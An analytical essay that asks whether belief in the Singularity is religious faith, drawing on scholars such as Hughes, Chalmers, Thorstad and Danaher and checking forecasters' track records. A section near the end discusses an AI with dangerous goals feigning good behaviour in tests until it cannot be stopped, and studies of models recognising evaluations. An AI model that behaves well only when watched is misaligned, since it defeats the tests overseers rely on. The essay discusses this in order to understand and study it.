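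Lastly, the movements depend on a charismatic leader and tend to collapse when the leader dies or loses credibility. Tirosh-Samuelson sees Kurzweil as such a leader and says he cultivates a "personal cult" like any other guru. Nobody can yet know whether his followers would disperse without him, but people who follow Yudkowsky's version of the idea do not depend on Kurzweil.

A group could meet all these criteria and still be right about computers. Amarasingam assumed for the sake of argument that the forecasts would come true, and asked how well futurology would then compete with traditional religions.

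Others used Amarasingam's label to dismiss futurology. Stray cited his paper in *The Singularity is Not Near*, writing that futurology is much like the belief that something momentous would happen in 2012, when a cycle in the Mayan calendar ended. The paper could not support that conclusion, because Amarasingam had not tested the forecasts. Stray made a more useful complaint of his own, that the Singularity had become a symbol of "vast but actually rather vague significance".

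### Christianity, the Enlightenment or both?

James Hughes, a sociologist and prominent transhumanist, traced the movement to the European Enlightenment. *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-Millennial Imagination, 1626–2030* (Hughes, 2012) starts with much older wishes found in many cultures. A king in the Mesopotamian *Epic of Gilgamesh* searches for immortality. A Buddhist text promises a kingdom without war or want, where people will live for 80,000 years. Hughes calls the belief that such a world is coming soon "millennialism," after the thousand-year reign of Christ.

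In his account, Enlightenment thinkers kept the wishes and proposed to satisfy them with science. Francis Bacon's novel *New Atlantis* (1626) describes scientists who prolong life and create new species. Denis Diderot suggested in *D'Alembert's Dream* (1769) that someone might take a brain apart and put it back together later, and that sophisticated machines might have minds.

Hughes's evidence weakens the case for a specifically Christian origin. If Mesopotamian poets and Buddhist monks wanted longer lives and a better society, Kurzweil could want them too without inheriting the wish from the Bible. But even if his ideas came from the Enlightenment, they could still have Christian roots. Hughes acknowledges that historians have long argued that the idea of progress is a secular form of Christian hope.

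The philosopher Hans Blumenberg rejected that theory in the 1960s and argued that the modern idea of progress developed independently. But some of its early champions did not separate progress from religion. Joseph Priestley, the eighteenth-century chemist and clergyman, believed that scientific progress was God's plan and that people had a duty to carry it out.

Tirosh-Samuelson, a historian of Jewish thought, treats transhumanism as a mixture of the religious and the secular. She calls it a "secularist faith", meaning one that turns religious hopes into secular goals and gives technology the power to save. But she considers the effort to improve health and abilities in the present "straightforwardly secular", and finds the religious themes mostly in the hope of living for ever inside a computer.

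Her argument that transhumanism functions as a religion is less convincing. She lists typical features of religions, including supernatural beings, ritual, prayer and a moral code, but the features she says transhumanism shares with religions are the pursuit of perfection, the fight against poverty and sickness, a belief that the future will be better, and a preoccupation with transcendence. A public health campaign could share the first three. She also predicts that transhumanism will "eventually" develop rituals, which implies that it had few or none when she wrote.

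The theologian Ronald Cole-Turner compared the Singularity with the Rapture. According to Tirosh-Samuelson's summary, he found that transhumanists and popular evangelical authors such as Hal Lindsey and Rick Warren both expect eternal life and a transformation of nature, and both believe the change has already begun. They disagree about how far people can control it. Cole-Turner also found that evangelical authors had adopted transhumanist themes, so some of the likeness may be recent and come from transhumanism.

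### Which influences are documented?

To establish descent, a historian needs evidence that one person read or heard another. Such evidence exists for some parts of the movement.

Nikolai Fedorov, a Russian Orthodox thinker who died in 1903, taught that humanity should unite to raise the dead by scientific means. Tirosh-Samuelson reports that he inspired leading scientists in Russian space exploration, and that the declaration of the Russian Transhumanist Association adopts his view. Kurzweil also hopes to bring back the dead, but she concedes that Kurzweil may not have known the details of Fedorov's theology, so the resemblance does not show that Fedorov influenced him.

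Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit priest and palaeontologist, believed that evolution was leading to a shared global mind and finally to union with God at an "Omega Point". The physicist Frank Tipler adopted the name and idea in *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), and identified the final state of the universe with God. Hughes notes that the futurist John Smart often compares his forecast of a "Global Brain" with Teilhard's writings. Kurzweil's history of evolution follows nearly the same order as Teilhard's, from matter through life and mind to a universe that is "waking up", but he does not say where he got it.

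The word "transhumanism" also has a partly religious history. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised it in 1957, had published *Religion without Revelation* thirty years earlier. He rejected supernatural explanations but spoke freely of destiny and the sacred. Later transhumanists' use of the word does not prove that they adopted his outlook.

Tirosh-Samuelson also reports the philosopher Michael Zimmerman's argument that Kurzweil owes a deep debt to G. W. F. Hegel, who described history as the process by which a divine spirit becomes conscious of itself. Zimmerman shows that Kurzweil's picture is like Hegel's. But Tirosh-Samuelson adds that the way Kurzweil's faith developed "requires a separate study", so Hegel's influence on him remains a conjecture.

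None of this applies to Good's argument, which he developed from ideas about neural networks and computers. The literary influence he admitted was secular. Geraci and Robinson mention that he advised readers to take science fiction seriously. The evidence for religious descent is strong for Tipler and the Russian transhumanists, suggestive for Kurzweil, and close to nonexistent for the intelligence explosion.

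### How the stories differ

Singularitarians have their own list of differences. A version that Hughes found on Wikipedia described the Singularity as a natural event that humans would cause, with an uncertain outcome, no privileges for insiders and no revenge on unbelievers. The list is fair to some members of the movement but too favorable to others.

| | Ancient apocalyptic writers | Moravec and Kurzweil | The Singularity Institute |
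|---|---|---|---|
| What is wrong now | Evil makes good people suffer | Bodies are slow, forgetful and mortal | People are dying, and nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe |
| What brings the change | God, by a fixed plan | Evolution and technology, which they consider unstoppable | Whoever builds the first superintelligence |
| Who benefits | The righteous | People who upload, and perhaps the dead | Everyone, if the design works |
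| What could go wrong | Nothing, since God cannot fail | People who stay behind may be destroyed | Everyone may die |

The clearest difference from religion is the absence of a god. In Hughes's 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, more than nine in ten respondents expected progress to come from human accomplishment, without divine intervention. In *The Cult of Kurzweil*, a discussion on the website LessWrong, one participant joked that if the Singularity is a religion, it is the only one "with a plausible mechanism of action". People can investigate whether a computer could improve its own design, but they have no comparable way to study how God will raise the dead.

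Human effort is a less reliable way to distinguish the movement from religion, because some religious people also expect to do the work themselves. Fedorov thought God had given humanity the task of defeating death. The Mormon Transhumanist Association suggests that people may one day use technology to resurrect one another as a religious duty.

Hughes thinks most Singularitarians expect that they and other well-connected technologists will merge with superintelligence while the rest of humanity stays behind. His main evidence is a claim by Moravec that an entity that fails to keep up with its neighbours "is likely to be eaten", and that this may be the usual fate of humans who "dally too long on slow Earth". Hughes compares the fate of these late adopters to damnation.

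In Moravec's grim forecast, survival depends on uploading in time, not on faith, so someone who had laughed at the Singularity for years could survive, while a devoted believer who could not afford to upload would not. Hughes also offers no survey showing that most Singularitarians expect this future.

Hughes is harsher about the Singularity Institute. He calls its programme "messianic" and a form of magical thinking, because a small, almost monastic group hoped to build a machine that would save everyone else. He had a stake in the dispute. By his own account, libertarians and Singularitarians had campaigned in 2009 to take over the board of the World Transhumanist Association, and had pushed out the left-wing transhumanists he sided with. His comparison also doesn't settle whether anyone could design a friendly superintelligence, and the plan was magical only if nobody could.

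The possibility of universal catastrophe is the hardest feature to fit into a story of salvation. Ruth Kline, the last member of an English sect called the Panacea Society, expected to live for ever with Jesus and her fellow believers in the Garden of Eden, which she believed was in Bedford. The Institute offered its supporters no such safety, since they would die along with everyone else if its research failed and somebody built an indifferent superintelligence.

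Scholars can still call this outlook apocalyptic. *Technological Millenarianism*, published by CenSAMM, a research centre set up by the Panacea Society's successor charity, uses its title term for beliefs in either a new golden age or the destruction of humanity. A category that broad is useful for collecting cases, but it also makes the label easy to apply, because it includes both engineers who expect a technology to save the world and those who expect it to kill everyone.

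### When does the origin of a belief matter?

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from, without examining the reasons for it, is the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure after dreaming of a snake seizing its own tail. Chemists accept the ring because of how benzene behaves, though dreams are a poor guide to chemistry. Likewise, a forecast about machines could turn out to be right even if it began as a religious hope.

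A belief's origin does matter when it explains why people would hold the belief whether or not it were true. Suppose a man says it is three o'clock, and we learn that he looked at a stopped clock. His word is no longer a reason to think it is three o'clock, but we have no reason to think he is wrong either.

Whether a religious origin weakens the case for the Singularity depends on why a person expects it. Someone may expect it mainly because many intelligent people do. If those people grew up with stories about a coming paradise that made them readier to believe in one, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

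For the same reason, the popularity of Kurzweil's ideas is weak evidence that they are true. Geraci describes how quickly they spread. *Rolling Stone* profiled Kurzweil, and the 2009 Tribeca Film Festival chose a documentary about him as one of 24 films from more than 2,200 submissions. An audience that already knows the story of the Last Judgment may find such ideas attractive whether or not the technology works.

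Good's argument depends much less on trust, because readers can examine each step themselves. Good's upbringing does not affect whether the steps hold.

Kurzweil's forecasts fall somewhere in between. Anyone can check his price data, but an inherited story could influence the dates he infers from them without his noticing. This is a good reason to compare his dates with estimates from people with different backgrounds.

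The same reasoning applies to disbelief. The sociologist William Sims Bainbridge, a transhumanist himself, tried to show that people with traditional religious beliefs tend to be more critical of technological enhancement. If he is right, some of them would reject the Singularity however good the arguments for it were, and their rejection would be weak evidence about whether it will happen.

### How much should resemblance count?

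A forecast's resemblance to failed prophecies can still be evidence against it if false forecasts tend to look more like prophecies than true forecasts do. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose that 10% of forecasts of radical change come true. Suppose also that 40% of the true forecasts look millennial, meaning that they promise an imminent and total transformation of the world, and that 80% of the false ones do. Out of 1,000 forecasts:

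- 100 are true, and 40 of those look millennial.
- 900 are false, and 720 of those look millennial.

Altogether 760 forecasts look millennial, and 40 of them are true. Learning that a forecast looks millennial therefore lowers the probability that it is true from 10% to 40/760, or about 5%.

The result depends on the gap between 40% and 80%. If true and false forecasts looked millennial equally often, the resemblance would leave the probability at 10%. The real gap is hard to estimate, because accurate forecasts of radical change can also sound like prophecy. In 1929 J. D. Bernal, a communist scientist, wrote about humans who would leave their natural bodies and link their brains to machines. Tirosh-Samuelson describes Bernal's faith in science as almost religious, yet credits him with predicting computers and artificial intelligence. One success does not settle the percentages, especially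 since people are more likely to remember forecasters who were right.

Direct evidence about the technology can easily outweigh a forecast's resemblance to religion. Suppose researchers found a result that was four times as likely if the forecast was true as if it was false. The odds that the forecast was true would rise from 1:18 to 4:18, and the probability from about 5% to about 18%.

Critics can also count the resemblance to religion twice. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) applied Geraci's comparison to current hopes for AI, then described fears that a superintelligence will destroy humanity and cited a list of dates that people had predicted for the apocalypse. Such a list might persuade a critic to give any new forecast of this kind only a 10% chance.

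Every prediction on that list looks apocalyptic, so the 10% already reflects the resemblance. Halving it to 5% because the Singularity also looks apocalyptic would count the same fact twice. The critic could treat the resemblance as new evidence only by starting from a record of radical forecasts of every kind, including those about railways, vaccines and nuclear weapons.

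## Is the belief held on faith or on evidence?

A belief can come from religion and still rest on good evidence, so critics need to test the charge of dogma separately. They can examine believers' arguments or check whether believers' predictions come true. Philosophers have mostly examined the arguments.

### The Bringsjords and fideism

Fideism means holding a belief on faith, without support from argument or observation. Bringsjord and Bringsjord, in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, accused believers in the Singularity of exactly this. Selmer Bringsjord, a logician and AI researcher, and Alexander Bringsjord wrote the piece in 2011 as an abstract for a collection of academic essays on the subject. Their argument runs as follows:

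1. The claim that the Singularity will come within about a century is "weighty-and-unseen". It would matter enormously, and nobody has observed it.
2. People can support such a belief with a deductive argument (rationalism) or by perceiving the thing directly (empiricism). Otherwise they must say that one ought to believe it without evidence (fideism).
3. The abstract arguments for the Singularity all fail.
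4. What people can perceive counts against it, because a sharp toddler "makes a mockery" of any computer that tries to use ordinary language.
5. Believers are therefore fideists, and fideism has no place in science or engineering.

The second step leaves out most of the evidence people use to predict the future. Nobody can perceive an event that has not happened yet, so no forecast can rest on direct perception of it. An astronomer predicts next year's eclipses by combining past observations with a theory. If that argument is acceptable, an argument from the history of computing might be too, and the dispute is then about how good it is.

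The conclusion does not follow from the third step either. A fideist thinks people should believe without evidence, so someone who offers a bad argument and thinks it is a good one is mistaken, not a fideist. Kurzweil published graphs and invited people to check them, so even if the graphs prove nothing, he was not asking anyone to believe on faith.

The toddler was a fair example in 2011. By 2026, chatbots could hold a fluent conversation on most subjects and write working programs. Anyone who counted the toddler's superiority as evidence against the Singularity should count the loss of that superiority as some evidence for it, though not proof.

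Selmer Bringsjord's better objection is to predictions based on computing speed. In an interview transcript from Mind Matters (2022), he said that they "reflect I think some kind of hardware fetish" and argued that the hard part is working out which processes the hardware should run. This is a serious problem for anyone who predicts the Singularity's date from the price of computing, but some defenders of the Singularity agree with him about hardware and do not base their arguments on it.

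### Floridi's two congregations

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, directed the charge of dogma at both sides. In *Should We Be Afraid of AI?*, an essay of 2016 for the magazine Aeon, he described a church of Singularitarians with three dogmas:

- Some form of superintelligence is likely in the foreseeable future.
- Humanity runs a major risk of being dominated by it.
- People alive today have a primary duty to prevent the Singularity or make sure it is benign.

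He called the opposing group "AItheists". They are certain that true AI is impossible, and he thought their certainty was as unjustified as the Singularitarians' faith. In his view, both groups were distracting people from the effects of real machines, which do useful work without being intelligent. He considered true AI logically possible but utterly implausible.

Floridi's three dogmas need different kinds of support. The likelihood of superintelligence is a forecast, the danger is a claim about what such a machine would do, and the duty is a moral claim. The duty can hold even if the forecast is quite doubtful. In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Müller (2020) argues that the Singularity is worth discussing even for people who consider it very improbable, because they might be wrong and the consequences would be so large. People insure their houses for the same reason, and doing so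 doesn't require faith that there will be a fire.

That reasoning justifies some attention but not an unlimited amount, since many unlikely disasters compete for the same money. Someone who wants to make the Singularity a top priority has to show that it is reasonably likely.

### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers made the most careful attempt to show this in *The Singularity* (2010). Best known for his work on consciousness, he thought the subject through after being invited to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit. He defined three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" is more intelligent than any human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

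Chalmers argued that there will be AI within centuries, AI+ within decades after that, and AI++ within decades after AI+. Each step holds only "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, a lack of motivation, or deliberate prevention.

| Premise | Main support | How much of it people have observed |
|---|---|---|
| There will be AI | Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, and the brain appears to be a machine that people could copy | Biologists have good evidence about evolution and the brain, but nobody has shown that engineers can match the result within centuries |
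| AI will lead to AI+ | Programmers can nearly always improve a program once they have written it | The record is long, but it comes from programs less capable than a human |
| AI+ will lead to AI++ | More intelligent designers can design more intelligent machines | Very little, mainly a comparison between Alan Turing and an average person |

The first premise is much less speculative than its critics suggest. Anyone who rejects it must think that something in the brain cannot be copied, that evolution had help or extraordinary luck, or that the task would take longer than a few centuries. Chalmers also avoided asking whether a machine could really understand anything. He measured intelligence by behaviour alone, because a machine that behaved superintelligently would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

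The second premise depends on how people first make an AI, because some methods are hard to extend. Human reproduction makes human-level intelligence every day, but as Chalmers remarked, getting better at it does not produce geniuses. Copying a brain has the same limitation, since a more accurate copy is only more like the original. Machine learning looks easier to extend, because engineers can usually improve a learning algorithm or train it for longer.

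The third premise, the intelligence explosion, relies on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent machines. If every generation of machines designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, intelligence grows by a factor of 1.1ⁿ after n generations, so the forty-ninth generation is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the original.

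If the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the process can run forever without raising intelligence by more than about 21% in total. An explosion therefore depends on how the gain changes from one generation to the next, and no one had measured this for machines that design machines. Chalmers considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. He answered that a small difference in ability between Turing and an average person had produced the difference between a computer and "nothing of importance".

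The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers give the argument as a talk. In an article carried by IEET, a transhumanist think tank, he complained that Chalmers would not define AI, AI+ or AI++, and that the phrase "absent defeaters" let Chalmers set aside any obstacle. The published paper defines the terms and says that not everything that stops a Singularity can count as a defeater, because otherwise the conclusion would be trivial. The argument would fail if well-funded researchers tried for centuries, with nobody stopping them, and got nowhere.

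Pigliucci still has a point about resource shortages. Chalmers admitted that the line between bad circumstances and a lack of ability is blurry, and that a shortage could fall on either side. If progress stopped because chips needed too much electricity, a defender could call the shortage a defeater and keep the argument.

Chalmers wrote about the singularity cautiously and relied on argument rather than faith. He thought software was the main obstacle and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he put its chance of arriving before 2100 at more than one-half. His argument may be wrong, but he laid it out clearly enough for opponents to see which steps to dispute.

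### Thorstad on growth

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, disputed the third premise in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He was willing to grant that machines might reach roughly human intelligence, but denied that anyone had good reason to expect them to quickly and far surpass it.

Thorstad argues in part that good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Moore's Law continued from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry kept adding researchers and money, while the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of eighteen. Thorstad thinks machines doing AI research would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem and not from the people working on it.

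He also expects bottlenecks. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit and cannot speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. An AI that could design a better chip in a second would still have to wait for someone to mine the materials and build the factory.

A trend that looks explosive can also flatten. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and Thorstad cites a 1960 model that projected an infinite population by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and he also cites a 2019 United Nations projection that population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

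His reply to the Turing example is convincing. The example comes from near the start of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful, so it is weak evidence about the hundredth round of improvement. Intelligence is also different from skill at designing machines. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they did not design a computer.

Thorstad's argument that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power is weaker. He cites research finding that exponential increases in computing produced only linear gains in measures such as chess and Go ratings. But chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Chalmers had already warned that the argument for an intelligence explosion can succeed on one scale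 of intelligence and fail on another, and neither philosopher has a scale that the other must accept.

Thorstad suggested the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus as one possible way to measure intelligence. This set of visual puzzles tests how efficiently a system learns new skills. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, verified a score of 97.5% for the model Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. This is impressive progress, but a test with a maximum score of 100% cannot show whether a machine is slightly better than people or a thousand times better.

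### Can growth accelerate when ideas get harder to find?

Diminishing returns by themselves do not rule out an intelligence explosion. Suppose that every doubling of AI capability takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before, and that AI systems do all the research. If each doubling also doubles the amount of research they can do in a month, the next doubling takes three-quarters as long. If the first takes 12 months, the second takes 9 and the third less than 7. Infinitely many doublings would fit into 48 months, although something would stop the process before then.

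If each doubling requires three times as much research as the last, each one takes longer instead, with successive doublings taking 12, 18 and 27 months. The threshold is twice as much research, below which progress speeds up even though ideas are getting harder to find.

Defenders have tried to estimate which side of the threshold real research falls on. The forum post *rebooting the singularity* (2025) announced a paper by Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, and a co-author, replying to Thorstad and other sceptics. In the comments, a critic and the co-author discussed an estimate from the history of software for linear programming, a standard method of optimisation. The estimate gives the number of times that software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles, so any value above one implies acceleration. Its 90% range ran from 0.82 to 2.42, which is compatible with both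 a runaway and a slowdown. In the terms of the example, each doubling might take from 1.3 to 2.3 times as much research as the one before.

In the same discussion, the co-author assumed that doubling computing power would about double the research done, because twice as many copies of an AI researcher could run. The critic answered that copies of one talented engineer would all share her blind spots. The co-author thought the copies could retrain and come up with new ideas, and pointed out that a company hiring ordinary engineers has to settle for weaker candidates as it grows. Both are guessing, but a laboratory could test the question by giving the same research problems to ten copies of one model and to a mixed group.

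Davidson and his colleague also defended a weaker hypothesis, which they considered almost as worrying for safety and much easier to support. Thorstad criticized this move in a podcast interview recorded in October 2025, Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*. He said people were using the word "weak" to "backpedal" from their original claim of accelerating growth to far beyond human intelligence. He acknowledged that some of his opponents had built models to answer him, but said he heard the other replies more often.

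Thorstad is right that the weak hypothesis is a different claim and needs its own evidence. But people who retreat to a more modest claim under criticism are usually responding to argument. The retreat is evasive only if they keep drawing the dramatic conclusions that depend on the stronger claim.

### Danaher and the well-behaved machine

Müller noticed that talk of superintelligence raises an old question from theology about how anyone could know the ways of an omniscient being. The philosopher John Danaher developed the comparison in *Why AI Doomsayers Are Like Sceptical Theists and Why It Matters* (2015).

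Sceptical theism is a reply to the problem of evil. A critic points to some terrible suffering and says that a good God would have no reason to allow it. The sceptical theist answers that God's knowledge is so much greater than ours that our failure to see a reason is no evidence that none exists. The reply protects belief in God, but if people cannot judge God's reasons at all, they also cannot be confident that any particular event is really bad, or that God is not deceiving them for some good purpose.

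Danaher found a similar argument in *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book. Bostrom considered a proposal to test an AI in a closed environment and release it only if it behaves well. He replied that good behaviour in the test would be no evidence of safety, because an AI with dangerous goals would see the advantage of behaving well until it was too strong to stop.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance that an AI is dangerous, and that a safe AI always passes the test. If a dangerous AI also always passes, a pass leaves the chance at 20%. If the test catches half of dangerous AIs, a pass lowers the chance to about 11%.

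Danaher thought the argument might discredit the pessimists, because a fear that no observation could reduce looks like dogma. He thought it could instead strengthen their case, because if nobody can test a superintelligence for safety, people have a good reason not to build one. He wanted both sides to say more clearly which kinds of possibility should count as reasons for worry.

The comparison with theology weakens once researchers can investigate whether a machine knows it is being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave AI models 1,000 records of conversations and tasks and asked which came from tests and which from real use. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect accuracy, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, while people scored 0.92. The ability that Bostrom's argument requires had begun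 to appear, though recognising a test is a long way from planning to deceive the testers.

Researchers can also interfere with a model's ability to recognise artificial situations. Anthropic's 2025 safety report for its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes patterns of activity inside the model that were associated with this recognition. When the company's researchers suppressed some of these patterns, the model sometimes misbehaved more often. An engineer can try this kind of experiment on a machine and see what changes, which a theologian cannot do with God.

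This makes the fear partly testable for existing models. If suppressing the recognition never changed any model's behaviour, that would be evidence against the claim that good behaviour in tests is an act. But the method depends on finding the right patterns, and a much more capable system might hide its reasoning where nobody knew to look. Someone who answers every reassuring result by appealing to a cleverer future machine is in the position Danaher described.

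### Do forecasters predict that AI will save them?

Forecasts with dates offer a more direct test. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala of the Singularity Institute used 257 published predictions about AI, made from 1950 onwards and collected by the Singularity Institute. Of these, 95 gave a timeline for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala reduced each timeline to a single date and compared it with the year of the prediction.

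More than a third of the forecasters predicted that human-level AI would arrive 15 to 25 years after they made their prediction. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and recent predictions looked much like old ones that had already failed.

The study also tested the idea that fear of death drives the belief. Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, had noticed that several of her colleagues expected mind uploading to arrive around the time they turned seventy. The writer Kevin Kelly generalized this into a rule that people predict that technology will save them just before they would otherwise die. Armstrong and Sotala compared the predicted dates with the forecasters' life expectancies and found no sign of the pattern.

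The larger sample shows no tendency for forecasters to pick dates late in their own lives, though a critic who looks only at Kurzweil and Good would see one. Kurzweil's dates fall late in his own life, and Good, who expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, turned 84 that year. But the young Yudkowsky chose a date when he would be in his early forties.

The sample has weaknesses. People who expect AI soon are more likely to publish a prediction than people who expect it in 300 years, and only some of the forecasters had any interest in living forever. The results still suggest a different bias from the one the critics proposed. Forecasters who apply for research grants are as tempted as those who fear death to choose a date about twenty years away, which is close enough to make their work seem important and far enough away that nobody will soon prove them wrong.

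### Which predictions have expired?

By late 2026, some of the movement's best-known dates had passed.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good (1965) | An ultraintelligent machine by 2000 | Failed |
| Yudkowsky (1996) | A Singularity by 2021 | Failed, after he had withdrawn it |
| Vinge (1993) | Greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years | Failed in 2023 |
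| Vinge (1993) | Not before 2005 or after 2030 | Open |
| Kurzweil | Supercomputers match the brain's computing capacity by 2010 | Roughly right, depending on the estimate of the brain |
| Kurzweil | AI that can do everything a human can by 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil | Mind uploading by 2030 | Open |
| Kurzweil | The Singularity by 2045 | Open |

Chalmers gives the dates for Good and Yudkowsky, and Müller gives Kurzweil's dates for supercomputers and uploading.

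Yudkowsky's prediction is the clearest failure. As a teenager, he reasoned that once machines matched humans, they would take two years to double their speed, then one year, then six months, so the series would end within four years. He based his date on extrapolated hardware trends. Chalmers noted in 2010 that Yudkowsky had marked the article containing this argument obsolete and no longer endorsed either the date or the argument from hardware. He gave up the prediction at least eleven years before it failed, and people don't usually treat an article of faith that way. However, he also stopped offering a date that critics could check.

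Vinge's record is mixed because he made two predictions in the same essay. The thirty-year deadline in one passed in 2023 without a machine that surpassed people in general. The wider range of dates in the other has four years left, and rapid progress in AI since 2020 makes it look much less foolish than it did when Horgan and Zorpette were writing.

Kurzweil estimated the brain's capacity at about 20 million billion calculations a second. The fastest supercomputer of 2010 reached less than a fifth of that, but machines passed the figure within about three years, which is close for a forecast made in the 1990s. Yet no computer of 2013 could think like a person, however fast it was, which supports Selmer Bringsjord's complaint about hardware.

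Kurzweil deserves some credit for not changing his main date. In 1999 he was already predicting human-level AI for 2029, and he has kept to it since. His prediction can therefore be proved wrong, unlike that of a forecaster who always says "in twenty years."

### Who should grade Kurzweil?

Kurzweil has also made many smaller predictions. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he reviewed those he had made for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He counted 147 and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. He treated the first two groups as successes, for a score of 86%.

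Armstrong later asked volunteers on the website LessWrong to grade the same chapter. They judged fewer than half of its statements true or mostly true. When he repeated the exercise with the book's predictions for 2019, the volunteers judged more than half false.

Much of the gap comes from how generously graders read the predictions. The book says that by 2009 people will create most text by speaking to a computer. Speech recognition existed by then, but most people were still typing. A grader who asks whether the technology was available will score this prediction higher than one who asks whether it came true as written.

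The volunteers' score is decent, because specific predictions about technology ten years ahead are difficult and random guesses would rarely be right. But it is much lower than the score Kurzweil gave himself, and his accuracy fell as he looked further ahead, which is a reason to be cautious about 2045. Most of the predictions also concerned devices such as portable computers, so even a perfect score would be only weak evidence that a machine can redesign itself.

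### What would change their minds?

People who hold a belief on evidence should be able to say what evidence would make them give it up. Several participants in this dispute have done so, some more precisely than others.

Thorstad asked for a plausible measure of intelligence that shows consistent exponential growth, and a reason to expect that growth to last through many rounds of self-improvement. The first request is fair, and a researcher could meet it. The second is harder to meet in advance because nobody can observe those rounds before they happen.

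Chalmers asked opponents to identify the obstacle that would stop an intelligence explosion. A demonstration that returns to intelligence diminish quickly would count heavily against his argument. The Bringsjords would accept a sound argument or direct perception as grounds for believing in the Singularity, but a warning would be useless by the time anyone could perceive it.

Some believers have named a measurement that could test their belief. *I put roughly 50% probability on feasibility of software-only singularity*, a forum post, considers whether AI could improve itself explosively without a matching increase in hardware. It estimates that AI algorithms improve three- to fourfold a year, while effective research labour grows 1.6-fold and hardware fourfold. If labour causes most of the improvement, automated researchers could set off explosive improvement. If hardware causes nearly all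 of it, the author thinks such an explosion is unlikely. An AI company could find out how much each contributes by increasing one while holding the other steady.

In 2002 Kurzweil went further and made a public $20,000 bet for charity that a computer would pass a Turing test by 2029. Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, took the other side. In a Turing test, judges hold typed conversations with people and a machine and try to tell which is which. The two men agreed on the rules in advance, including three judges and two-hour interviews, so neither can grade his own prediction.

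## Do its followers behave like members of a religion?

Critics who call the movement a cult need evidence about conduct, because a person can hold a belief for good reasons and still belong to a group that behaves like a sect. In *The Future of Religion* (1985), the sociologists Rodney Stark and William Sims Bainbridge used "cult" neutrally, for a group whose religious ideas are new to the society around it, and sorted cults by how much they ask of people. The followers of an "audience cult" read books and go to lectures without joining anything. A "client cult" provides a service, as an astrologer does. Only a "cult movement" is a full religious organisation, with members and worship. By this scheme, most of Kurzweil's admirers form an audience cult at most.

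Newspapers usually use "cult" to mean a high-control group, one that governs how its members live. Such a group need not be religious. In a 2004 book on how these groups keep their members, the sociologist Janja Lalich compared Heaven's Gate, whose members killed themselves in 1997 because they expected to board a spacecraft, with the Democratic Workers Party, a Marxist organisation she had once belonged to. Not all religious groups exert this kind of control. Members of a parish church, for example, can usually leave.

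Four kinds of conduct help to place a group:

| Test | Most clubs and campaigns | High-control groups |
|---|---|---|
| Ritual | Customs that members may skip | Frequent rites that members must attend |
| Authority | Members contradict their leaders | The leader's word settles questions of fact and of private life |
| Dissent | Members argue with critics or ignore them | Members punish critics and refuse to hear them |
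| Leaving | People lose a hobby and perhaps some friends | People lose their home, income and family at once |

Ritual is the best indicator of whether a group is religious, while the other three criteria measure control. Groups within the Singularity movement would score very differently from one another.

### The openly religious groups

The Turing Church, founded by the Italian physicist Giulio Prisco, aims to lead humanity to the next stage of evolution and use technology to create God. According to the Swiss broadcaster SRF, it has no altar or steeple but has a Discord server, a Facebook page and a newsletter. In *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology*, Cannon (2011), who had taken part in the group, called it "basically a discussion group" for religiously inclined transhumanists. He denied that anything secretive went on, and wrote that members sometimes met in private because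 some subjects are easier to discuss among like-minded people.

Lincoln Cannon, then president of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, described the group as neither a religious organisation nor an affiliate of one, though it supports its members in whatever religion they have. He rejected blind faith, wrote that he was not necessarily a Singularitarian, and asked whether that made him a heretic. He expected the religious view of the Singularity to win out over the secular one, because he thought nothing motivates religious people more, but fifteen years later the openly religious groups are still marginal.

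Terasem, which the entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt co-founded in 2004, comes closer to an organised religion. Its creed holds that life is purposeful, death is optional, God is technological and love is essential. Followers store "mindfiles", records of their memories and opinions, from which they hope future software can recreate them. They can keep any religion they already have, so they give up little by joining or leaving.

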